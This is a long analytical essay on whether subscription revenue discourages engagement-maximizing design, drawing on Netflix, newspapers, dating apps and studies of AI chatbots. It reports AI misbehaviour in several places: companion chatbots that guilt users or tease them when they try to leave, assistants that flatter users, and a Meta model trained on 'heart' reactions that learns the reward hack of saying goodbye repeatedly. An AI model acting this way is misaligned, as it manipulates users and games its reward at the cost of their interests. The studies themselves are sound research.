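A paywall also changes who reads a newspaper, which could give the newspaper a reason to change its political slant. *Paywalls* (Ang, Moorthy and colleagues, 2026) combined records of when US daily newspapers adopted paywalls with data on households' web browsing. Local readership fell, and the remaining audience was wealthier. People who stopped reading the local paper moved to national outlets, which lean more liberal. These findings don't show whether newspapers changed their slant to please the readers who still paid.

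### The same product with and without ads

In an ideal test of the subscription argument, one company would develop two versions of a product for several years, one funded by ads and the other by fees, with a separate team for each. The available comparisons are only between versions of a product that are the same except that one has no ads.

In one of them, Medill followed 6,994 people who took out digital subscriptions to a single news site between September 2017 and October 2018. Subscribers still saw ads unless they had installed an ad blocker, as 46% had. Among people with similar reading patterns, those with blockers were more likely to keep subscribing. People who read more pages were more likely to cancel if they had no blocker, but the number of pages made little difference among those who had one (Medill Local News Initiative, *Readers With Ad Blockers More Likely to Keep Subscriptions,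 Medill Study Finds*, 2019).

Malthouse's explanation, that every extra page exposed readers to more irritating ads, is plausible, though people who install ad blockers may differ from other readers in ways that also affect cancellation. A publisher that sells both subscriptions and ads earns ad revenue from each page view but may lose subscription revenue later. OpenAI faces a similar trade-off with ChatGPT Go, whose subscribers also pay and see ads.

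The damage can take a long time to appear. Sigerson and colleagues report that in the Pandora experiment, changing the number of ads could have more than twice as large an effect after a year as after two months. OpenAI had run ads in ChatGPT for about six weeks when it said they hadn't affected trust.

These comparisons, like the experiment that hid most ads on Facebook, show how ads affect users but not how ad revenue affects editors' or engineers' decisions.

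### How Netflix came to optimize viewing

Netflix once made the same argument that AI companies make now. In *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that all of Netflix's revenue came from monthly fees and that members could cancel easily, so they considered maximizing revenue "fairly equivalent" to maximizing the value members got from the service. Changes to the recommender, the software that chooses which titles to show each member, were mainly meant to increase the share of members who kept subscribing.

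That goal was hard to use. Monthly churn was already in the low single digits, and much of it came from failed payments, so a new algorithm could prevent few cancellations. The tests also had to be large. If half the members in a test stay until the end, Netflix needs about two million people in each group to detect a difference in retention of 0.1 percentage points.

Netflix noticed that viewing time and retention improved together, and viewing time is easier to improve. So it ran A/B tests for two to six months and judged algorithms by both measures. Each year, several changes clearly improved retention, and more increased viewing without a detectable effect on retention.

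Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that when retention rose but viewing didn't, the team usually assumed the result was a fluke and ran the test again, and the gain usually disappeared. Retesting was statistically sensible, but it also meant that a change that left members happier while they watched less would have had to meet a higher standard of proof than one that kept them watching.

Later work at Netflix made the substitution more systematic. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reexamined 200 tests and found that conclusions based on 14 days of data agreed with those based on 63 days about 95% of the time. This is reassuring about effects that appear within two months, but it can't rule out effects that take a year.

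Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, explains when a company should trust a quick measure over the one it really cares about. The method scores each version of the product as

a × (effect on the quick measure) + (1 − a) × (effect on the real goal)

where *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. In a small test, chance swamps the effect on the real goal, so *a* should be high. As the test grows, *a* should shrink toward zero.

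Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests in which the quick measure was clicks and the goal was plays. About 60% of the versions had a detectable effect on clicks, but only 25% had one on plays. With five million members in each group, the best formula still gave clicks 52% of the weight. With fewer than about two million, it gave plays no weight. Plays are also only a stand-in for renewals. A team that wants only renewals can therefore have good statistical reasons to choose a design mostly because people click on it.

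In Chou's simulations, a team that looked only at the quick measure often approved changes that did nothing for the real goal, and this error usually became more common as its tests got larger. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* that optimizing too heavily for clicks promotes clickbait. Netflix tries to avoid this by combining several reactions, such as whether a member finished a show and gave it a thumbs-up. Even then, models that scored better on such measures often made no difference in live tests or made things worse.

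Spotify, which sells both subscriptions and ads, often aims for long-term retention too, according to its *When Proxy Metrics Break*. The company's guide *Proxy metric* says that a team told to increase time on page will eventually release changes that increase it without making anyone more satisfied.

Renewals aren't a perfect target either. Netflix's Todd Yellin told the podcast host Rob Markey that when retention is the measure, the obvious thing to do is make the cancel button harder to notice. A company that did this would keep more subscribers without improving its service.

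Netflix members did benefit from its recommender. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt credited years of work on personalization with cutting monthly churn by several percentage points and saving more than $1 billion a year. The recommender also spread viewing across many more titles, including niche ones that broadcast television couldn't have supported. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* describes later research in which Netflix's system led to more viewing, and more varied viewing, than simpler recommenders did.

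In November 2022 Netflix introduced a cheaper plan with ads, so its revenue no longer comes only from fees. Viewing time used to be a rough guide to which subscribers would renew, but on the new plan viewing also brings in ad revenue.

### Quality can take months to pay off

Sigerson and colleagues agree with Netflix that short tests usually show correctly whether a change helps or hurts. The experts at their workshop thought it rare for a change to look good at first and turn out badly, or the reverse, but they named changes to content quality as an exception.

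YouTube, for example, gave a lower ranking to videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. People were watching 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Facebook ran roughly the reverse experiment, switching off some of its protections against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active and were shown about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook limited its notifications to relevant ones, users spent less time on it at first, but within a year they were spending more than before.

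All these companies sold ads. Measuring for long enough showed them a financial reason to improve quality, but a few weeks of data would have led them to the wrong decision. How far ahead a company looks may therefore matter as much as who pays it. Subscriptions could help by making a company think about next year's renewals, but only if it waits to see them. The workshop's participants confirmed that tests of ordinary length measure renewals poorly.

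They also described how a good measure can stop being useful once a team tries to raise it. For example, people who are active seven days after a change may also tend to be active at 60 days. But a team could send everyone a notification on day seven, which would raise activity that day without affecting activity at 60 days.

### Streaks and dating apps

Duolingo, a language-learning app, offers free lessons with ads and a paid plan without them. It shows learners their streak, the number of consecutive days on which they have completed a lesson, and reports daily users prominently to investors. A streak rewards people for coming back each day, even if only for a two-minute lesson. This suits both sources of income, since free users with long streaks see more ads and subscribers with long streaks may be less willing to cancel.

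Duolingo's streak, the count of consecutive days a learner has practiced, may suit the learner as well as the company, because regular practice is a good way to study a language. It becomes a problem when someone who has learned enough, or who needs a harder course, keeps doing easy lessons to protect the streak. Because Duolingo combines ads and subscriptions, its example can't show which matters more, but it does show that a company can sell a paid plan and still design its app around daily return.

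Dating apps pose a sharper problem because many users leave once they find a partner. Suppose an app charges $30 a month. A user who finds a partner after two months has paid $60, while one who finds a partner after six has paid $180. The quicker match is better for the company only if the couple's recommendations bring in more than $120 in additional fees.

On Valentine's Day in 2024, a group of users sued Match Group, the owner of Tinder and Hinge, in a federal court in California, alleging that its apps encourage compulsive use (Ortutay, 2024, *Dateless?*). They claimed that game-like features trap people in "a perpetually pay-to-play loop" and keep them buying subscriptions and other perks, although Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted" (Michigan Public). Match called the claims "preposterous" and said that countless people had deleted its apps after meeting partners on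 them (Top Class Actions, 2024).

On December 5, 2024, a magistrate judge said the dispute should go to arbitration, as Whitford (2024) reported in *Match Group addictive design lawsuit should be arbitrated, US judge says*. The users would have to bring their claims individually, and the court put the collective case on hold, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *Dating app class-action must go to arbitration* (2024). The suit offers a clear account of how subscriptions could reward failure, but because the court didn't decide who was right, it doesn't establish that Match designed its apps that way.

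### What companion chatbots do when people say goodbye

Companion chatbots are the closest of these products to an AI assistant. Apps such as Replika and Character.ai run on language models and offer friendship, romance or emotional support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave.

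The researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with each chatbot and then sent a standard farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now." They repeated this 200 times per app and read the replies, counting a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, offered a reason to stay or ignored the goodbye. The table also gives each app's sources of income at the time.

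| App | Ads | Paid extras | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

Excluding Flourish, the average was 37.4%. The two worst apps carried ads, but so did Chai, which did better than both of the ad-free apps that sold extras. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of ads from the apps' other differences. Replika's 31% is more informative because it shows that an app can do this often without having advertisers.

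Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. The app had no ads or paid extras, so its perfect score could reflect its purpose, its lack of commercial pressure, or both.

De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether any of the companies intended these replies. A model might have learned to produce them in training, or a developer might have asked for them. PolyBuzz and Character.ai also offer millions of characters, many written by users, some of whom may have wanted a clingy character.

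To find out whether such replies work, the researchers built their own chatbot and had 1,161 American adults talk to it for 15 minutes. When participants said goodbye, the chatbot answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies modeled on the real apps. Participants were then free to leave. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and imagined that it came from an app they used. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to stop using the app and how likely they were to criticize it to others.

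| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Would stop using it | Would criticize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 0.23 | 46 | 35 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 74 | 67 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 | 39 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 70 | 62 |

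Every manipulative reply kept people talking longer. The teaser about "one more thing" worked best, raising the average time after the goodbye from 16 seconds to 98. People stayed out of curiosity about the teaser, or because the pushier replies made them angry enough to answer back, rather than out of enjoyment. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued and found that three-quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, even when the chatbot had just written that it was grabbing them by the arm.

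In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the teaser worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't require a long relationship with the chatbot.

For a company that depends on subscriptions, the columns about quitting and criticism matter more than the number of messages. They suggest that subscriptions would discourage the neediest replies, which lengthen a conversation but make people want to cancel. The teaser is more worrying because it kept people talking the longest and made them no more likely to say they would leave or complain. Fear of cancellations therefore gives a company little reason to remove it.

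A flat-rate seller has little to gain from 82 more seconds of chat either. The teaser would benefit the seller only if it also brought people back the next day, and the experiments didn't follow anyone that long. The participants were also talking to an unfamiliar chatbot in a paid study. What people say about cancelling an imaginary app may not match what they do with a real one.

### How much of this carries over to assistants

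Usage is a better measure of value in entertainment than in work. People pay Netflix to watch things, so viewing time is a reasonable, if imperfect, sign that they are getting what they want. But someone who needs ten messages to fix a spreadsheet with an AI assistant has been served worse than someone who needs two. If an AI company used message counts the way Netflix uses viewing time, it would count the extra messages caused by its assistant's mistakes as a sign of success.

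Return visits are a better measure for an assistant, since people with work to do will go back to a tool that helped. But users can miss bad advice from an assistant, whereas a newspaper subscriber can usually tell local reporting from a wire story and a Netflix member knows whether a film was boring. The link Medill found between quality and renewal could therefore be weaker for assistants.

A dating app loses subscribers when it succeeds, and an AI assistant has the same problem with some uses but not others. Programmers and accountants always have another task, so solving today's problem quickly helps keep them as customers. Someone who wants help with a job search, a divorce or an exam may stop paying once it is over. A subscription therefore gives the company a small reason to prolong this kind of help, though it would be hard to do this without also annoying the customers who have more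 work waiting.

Companion apps share the most technology with assistants, and some people also use ChatGPT for company, as the protests over the withdrawal of GPT-4o showed. For those users, the farewell study is more relevant than the evidence from newspapers. Someone who wants a formula checked would only be irritated by a chatbot that begged them to stay. For that person, an offer of "one more thing" at the end of a complete answer is the milder tactic to watch for.

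AI companies' subscribers cancel much more often than Netflix's, so a change that affects cancellation should be easier to detect. If monthly churn is 8% and a new version of the assistant lowers it to 7.5%, a test would need about 23,000 subscribers in each group to detect the difference, by the standard Netflix used for its figure of two million. OpenAI has far more subscribers than that, and could test directly whether a warmer or more flattering version keeps more people paying, if it were willing to wait until everyone in the test had faced a renewal.

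## Whether flattery brings people back

If flattery doesn't bring people back, a company that depends on renewals has little reason to flatter. People say they would return to an assistant that takes their side in a personal conflict. But when researchers made an ordinary assistant more flattering, people were, if anything, slightly less keen to use it again.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

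The best-known evidence comes from two experiments on personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who is in the wrong. The voters had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read an AI reply that agreed with either the poster or the voters.

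In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to use the AI for similar questions in future. The average rating was 13% higher for the flattering version in both experiments, a difference of about 0.6 points in the live chats. These ratings measure only how likely participants said they were to return, since nobody in the study had a chance to do so.

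Participants also trusted the flattering version more and rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. But it left them more convinced they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends.

The journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, appeared in Science in March 2026 and brought the total to 2,405 participants. In the added experiment, telling people that a human had written the reply raised the return rating by 0.67 points, while flattery raised it by 0.96. In the original Reddit experiment, a warmer and chattier style had no significant effect on the return rating, so people seem to have responded to the agreement rather than the friendliness.

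The main weakness is that the live experiment compared a flattering chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial assistants do, with one instructed to condemn those actions. The result therefore shows that people prefer something like an ordinary assistant to a disapproving one, but not that a company could attract more users by flattering them more than it already does. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval.

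### Adding flattery to an ordinary assistant

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested what happens when an ordinary assistant becomes more flattering. They gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30 decision tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing $3 with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and for about two-thirds of the tasks they then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

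One version of the chatbot imitated products like ChatGPT. The other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. In the ordinary version, 62% of the chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% in the more flattering one. Participants used both versions without knowing which was which.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 and chose whether to keep it or switch to a different one for a later conversation. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices could take effect, which gave everyone some reason to choose honestly. The researchers also varied the underlying model so they could compare the effect of flattery with that of a newer model.

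| Measure | Average | Effect of more flattery | Effect of using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, 1 to 5 | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, 1 to 5 | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Chose the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

The effects of flattery are tiny, and the fall in repeat choices could be chance. The margin of error runs from a drop of about three points to almost no change, so a large gain from extra flattery is unlikely, at least for these tasks. The newer model had a much bigger effect, as people who expect subscriptions to reward quality would predict.

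The more flattering chatbot made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did, but they didn't like it any better. It also seemed to improve their accuracy less on tasks with a correct answer, though that difference wasn't always statistically significant.

Conlon and Schwardmann then compared their chatbots with 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sent each model 60 standard opening messages, one for each possible leaning on each task. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its more flattering one.

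Models released since 2024 showed only a slight upward trend in sycophancy, which could easily be chance. Even if the trend is real, models would take about ten years at that rate to become as sycophantic as the flattering chatbot. This is some evidence that companies are not competing to flatter users, but it covers only first replies to short questions, mostly about economic decisions, from models running under the researchers' instructions. Assistants could behave quite differently in long conversations about personal matters, such as a user's marriage.

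### How both results can be right

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment used mostly economic decisions, so it may miss the conversations in which flattery is most attractive. In some of the tasks, participants lost a bonus if they got the answer wrong, so they had a reason to want accuracy, as someone asking about a tax bill does. Someone describing a fight with a sister may want sympathy. Participants were also more likely to want a chatbot's help with complex tasks and tasks that had a correct answer, and less likely to want it with moral ones.

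The studies also used different measures. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do, while Conlon and Schwardmann had them make a choice that had a 1% chance of affecting one short conversation. The choice is better evidence, although the incentive was weak.

The third difference is the comparison, and another experiment partly addresses it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% picked the flattering chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the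 most useful advice.

So people's dislike of being condemned can't fully explain why flattery appeals to them in personal matters. However, the researchers used a second AI step to strip any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, which probably made it less warm than the products people are used to.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near users' "bliss point," the amount of validation they like best. Suppose users are happiest when 65% of an assistant's arguments support them. Raising the share from an even-handed 50% to 62% would please them, but raising it to 77% would put them off. A preferred level like this would reconcile the experiments' results, but nobody has measured it, and it may be higher for a quarrel than for a tax bill.

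If users prefer a certain level of flattery, that would limit how much companies flatter them, but it wouldn't necessarily protect them. In the live conversations about personal conflicts, a chatbot about as agreeable as commercial assistants left people 10% less willing to make amends than a disapproving one did. If users like that level best, a company that wants them to return has little reason to make its assistant less agreeable.

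### Whether people notice

People can only avoid flattery if they recognize it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied discussions from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had tested the assistant by proposing deliberately bad business ideas, and others had asked about their own situation while pretending to be someone else. Some had compared its answers with those of Claude or Gemini.

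Many users found the flattery irritating, especially the praise at the start of an answer. One wanted ChatGPT to "just answer the damn question directly." Some wrote instructions to make it more critical, so a customer who dislikes flattery doesn't have to cancel to avoid it. But people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought out affirming answers. A company could therefore lose customers whether it flatters everyone or stops.

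Noshin and colleagues found these discussions by searching for words related to sycophancy, so most of the people in them had already noticed it. Less suspicious users may not notice it. In the experiments on personal conflicts, participants called the chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often when it flattered them as when it didn't.

Flattery may also affect what people believe. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), on four divisive political issues. Standard models didn't change people's attitudes, but models that were explicitly sycophantic, or explicitly the opposite, sometimes did. A user who leaves a conversation more confident has less reason to suspect that the assistant was just being agreeable, though a change in attitude doesn't mean that someone will come back.

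### Three weeks of agreement

Most of these experiments lasted under an hour, while a monthly subscriber has several weeks to get used to an assistant or tire of it. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants talked to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot 12 times over three weeks, except for a control group that had no chatbot. The suggested topics involved doubtful decisions, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that agreement could do harm.

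From the start, the flattering chatbot made people feel more understood than the neutral one did, and the gap widened over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, people were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives, rating their interactions with other people at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent about as much time with others as before. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot made human conversation seem worse by comparison, because it made people feel understood with so little effort.

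The trial comes close to measuring whether people come back, since participants could drop out. About 84% of those with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, and dropout did not differ significantly between the three chatbots. But participants received a $10 bonus for finishing, on top of their regular pay, so even those who were bored with the chatbot had a reason to return. The similar dropout rates are therefore weak evidence of what people would do on their own.

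### Heavy use and loneliness

OpenAI has treated people returning often as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful, but a study it ran with MIT found that heavier use was associated with worse outcomes. The study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), followed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly gave them a text version, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and either assigned them personal or impersonal topics or let them choose their own.

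People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, socialized less, and reported more compulsive use. The companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), divided participants into ten groups by total time. The heaviest users were significantly more dependent and socialized significantly less at the end of the study than at the start.

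The extra time may not have caused the harm. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants decided how long to talk. A breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for what happened to them later.

Other features of the study add to the uncertainty:

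- Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed it, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed.
- The first measurements of dependence and compulsive use came after a week of chatting, so they missed any change in that week.
- There was no group without a chatbot. Participants were slightly less lonely on average by the end, but the season or the holidays could explain that.

Everyone in the study also had to show up every day, so it measured time spent rather than whether people chose to return. It is therefore better evidence about long sessions, which a flat-rate seller has reason to discourage, than about the regular visits that might support renewals.

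The randomized part of the study showed that design affects how long people talk: they averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. But among people who spent the same amount of time, those using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text, so time alone is a poor guide to whether an assistant helps or harms someone. To measure the effect of time itself, researchers would have to vary it at random, for instance by capping some people's daily use.

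### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but a person can crave something that has become less enjoyable. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens with AI. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks.

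The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and acted eager for a relationship. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. They found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout.

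People's attachment, however, grew over the weeks. They felt sadder about conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. Those who had used a warm version also finished about 6 points higher, on a 100-point scale, in their interest in seeking AI companionship in future. But warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional health or social lives.

Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. The pattern isn't a diagnosis of addiction, and 45% of participants came to both like and want the chatbot more.

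The trial's results give a subscription company reasons both for and against making its assistant warmer. New monthly subscribers first have to decide whether to renew after about four weeks. By then most of the initial appeal had worn off, which should make warmth less profitable, but attachment had grown, which could make it more profitable. The moderately warm version produced the most appeal and attachment, while the warmest put people off, which is further evidence that users have a preferred level, at least for warmth.

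Warmth isn't the same as flattery, however. A chatbot can tell jokes and ask about someone's day while disagreeing with everything they say. The study also measured wanting mainly by asking people about their feelings and plans. Its one test of behavior offered participants the chance to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot at the end. Overall, 44% did so, but people with warm versions, as a group, were no more likely to stay than people with cold ones.

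The two longer trials show that an assistant can become more attractive to people without improving their lives. But an assistant that helps people can also attract them. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, and people chose it again at least as often as the more flattering one. A return visit to check a tax calculation is therefore better evidence of benefit than one to hear that a sister is being unreasonable, but a company that only counts visits can't tell them apart.

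### No evidence yet on paid renewal

None of these studies measured whether flattery makes people renew a paid subscription. In most of the experiments, the researchers paid the participants, and someone who would talk to a flattering chatbot for free might not pay $20 a month for it.

The trials were also too small to detect the effects that matter to a large company. Ibrahim and colleagues had roughly 340 people in each group. If those people had been subscribers with a monthly churn of 8%, flattery would have had to change that rate by about four percentage points for the effect to be distinguishable from chance. But at a monthly profit of $15 per subscriber, even cutting churn from 8% to 7.5% raises each subscriber's lifetime value by $12.50, or $125 million for every ten million subscribers.

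OpenAI A/B tested its flattering GPT-4o update before releasing it in April 2025, and Meta has reported a correlation between users' reactions to its assistant and retention, but neither result measures how many subscribers renew.

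## How user reactions enter model training

A company that lets users' reactions decide what its assistant learns, or which version it releases, can end up with a flattering assistant even if it doesn't know whether flattery sells subscriptions. Meta has published two detailed accounts of how it uses reactions in this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal less about their methods, but they say whose conversations they may use.

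### Three routes from a reaction to a model

1. The company uses reactions to train a reward model, whose scores then shape the assistant.
2. It uses reactions, or predictions of them, to pick the conversations and answers that the assistant will learn to imitate.
3. It releases the version that does best in an A/B test.

The first route affects the model most directly because it can adjust the assistant after every practice answer. The third works even if the company never trains on any user's conversations, because it requires only counting what people do.

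However user reactions enter training, the company also has to choose which reaction to count. Training on hearts, further messages or next-day returns can each favor a different kind of answer.

### Training an assistant to earn hearts

Meta AI users can react to an answer with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 model to earn more of these reactions.

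The researchers wanted a reaction that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test that link, they compared people's reactions on their first day with whether they were active between days 8 and 14. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of being active were 8% higher, which would raise a 40% chance of returning to about 42%. The odds were 5% higher when the share of thumbs-up was 10 points higher, and 7% lower when the share of thumbs-down was 10 points higher.

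This correlation doesn't show that hearts make people return. Someone who already likes the product may give more hearts and return more often, and the researchers could adjust only for things like how many messages a person sent on the first day. Ten points is also a huge difference, because only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. If the share means hearts per message, the most successful version in the experiment added 0.028 points. Even if the whole correlation were causal, that increase would raise a 40% return rate to 40.005%.

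The reward model learned from a million conversations, a tenth of which had received a heart. It predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts Meta saw in live tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave an assistant a lower score for rightly refusing a request.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the assistant. All three used a weight of 0.7 for a helpfulness score and 0.3 for a safety score, both based on expert raters' judgments, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. For each training prompt, the model wrote four answers and learned from the one that scored best. The researchers tested each version on at least a million messages from real users.

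| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is about 280 more hearts per million messages. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a margin of error from under 1% to about 19%. Helpfulness fell by roughly 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one, though this score is a reward model's estimate of what experts would prefer. The safety figures come from prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, so ordinary users would see far fewer violations.

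Answers grew more cheerful but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Sympathy is often appropriate in such conversations, but it can turn into agreement. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve users' well-being, warns that when ratings reward affirmation, models learn to confuse emotional support with endorsing the user's beliefs.

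The version with the largest weight also learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. When one user typed gibberish, the model said goodbye again and again. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

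Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, which a company that wanted longer sessions would consider a failure. Meta depends on advertising, yet it chose a reaction that rewarded ending the conversation. The choice of reaction can therefore affect a model's habits more than the company's source of income does.

### How a slight preference grows

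Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much training can strengthen raters' slight preference for agreeable answers.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 30% of the answers the model might give agree with it. The reward model scores every agreeing answer half a point higher than every answer that corrects the user. In the standard mathematical description of this training, the odds of agreement become

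new odds = old odds × e^(β × 0.5)

where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores. At β = 1, the share of answers that agree with the user rises from 30% to 41%. At β = 2 it reaches 54%, and at β = 4 it reaches 76%. The half-point preference stays the same throughout.

Real scores vary from answer to answer. Gentle training increases agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Harder training gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can increase agreement even if correcting answers score higher on average.

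The same mathematics implies that training reduces sycophancy if raters prefer corrections. If the model states a fact so consistently that it almost never agrees with a user's mistake, training has almost nothing to amplify. Sycophancy should therefore grow most where the model's answers already vary, as they might when a user asks whether a business plan is any good.

In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often gave higher scores to agreeing answers on some prompts, and that these gaps in scores shifted the model's behavior in every setup they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of agreeing answers. The penalty is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising, so the model stays as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. But the developer has to know when the user is wrong, which is easier for arithmetic than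 for a family quarrel.

### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 versions of the model behind these characters, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. The stated goal was to increase engagement.

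The team trained small models to predict several user reactions and ended up using two: whether the user would give a thumbs-up, and whether the user would send another message within 10 minutes. An existing model wrote several replies to a real user's message. Software ranked the replies, mainly by how engaging paid annotators would find them, with the two predictions as additional scores. If the best reply scored high enough, it became a training example for the next version to imitate.

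Like message counts, this measure suits a character that people chat with for fun better than it suits an assistant. A user who gets a half-explained tax rule is more likely to send another message within 10 minutes than one who gets a clear explanation.

Nie and colleagues decided against using the predictions directly as rewards because the model could exploit them too easily. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer later, so the predictor favored long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments. The researchers compare this with ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Using the predictions only to choose examples limits the damage, but it still favors the same kinds of replies.

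Meta then compared each new version with the old one in a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. The team measured two kinds of engagement:

- Breadth is how regularly people use the product. Someone who chats on three days out of seven scores three-sevenths.
- Depth is the total amount of use among people who used it at all during the week. The paper doesn't specify whether this means messages, minutes or something else.

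Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Version 14 raised breadth more than version 11 did (8.8% versus 4.5%) but raised depth less (11.2% versus 18.2%). A company selling flat-rate subscriptions would probably prefer version 14, which brought people back more regularly and added less to the computing bill.

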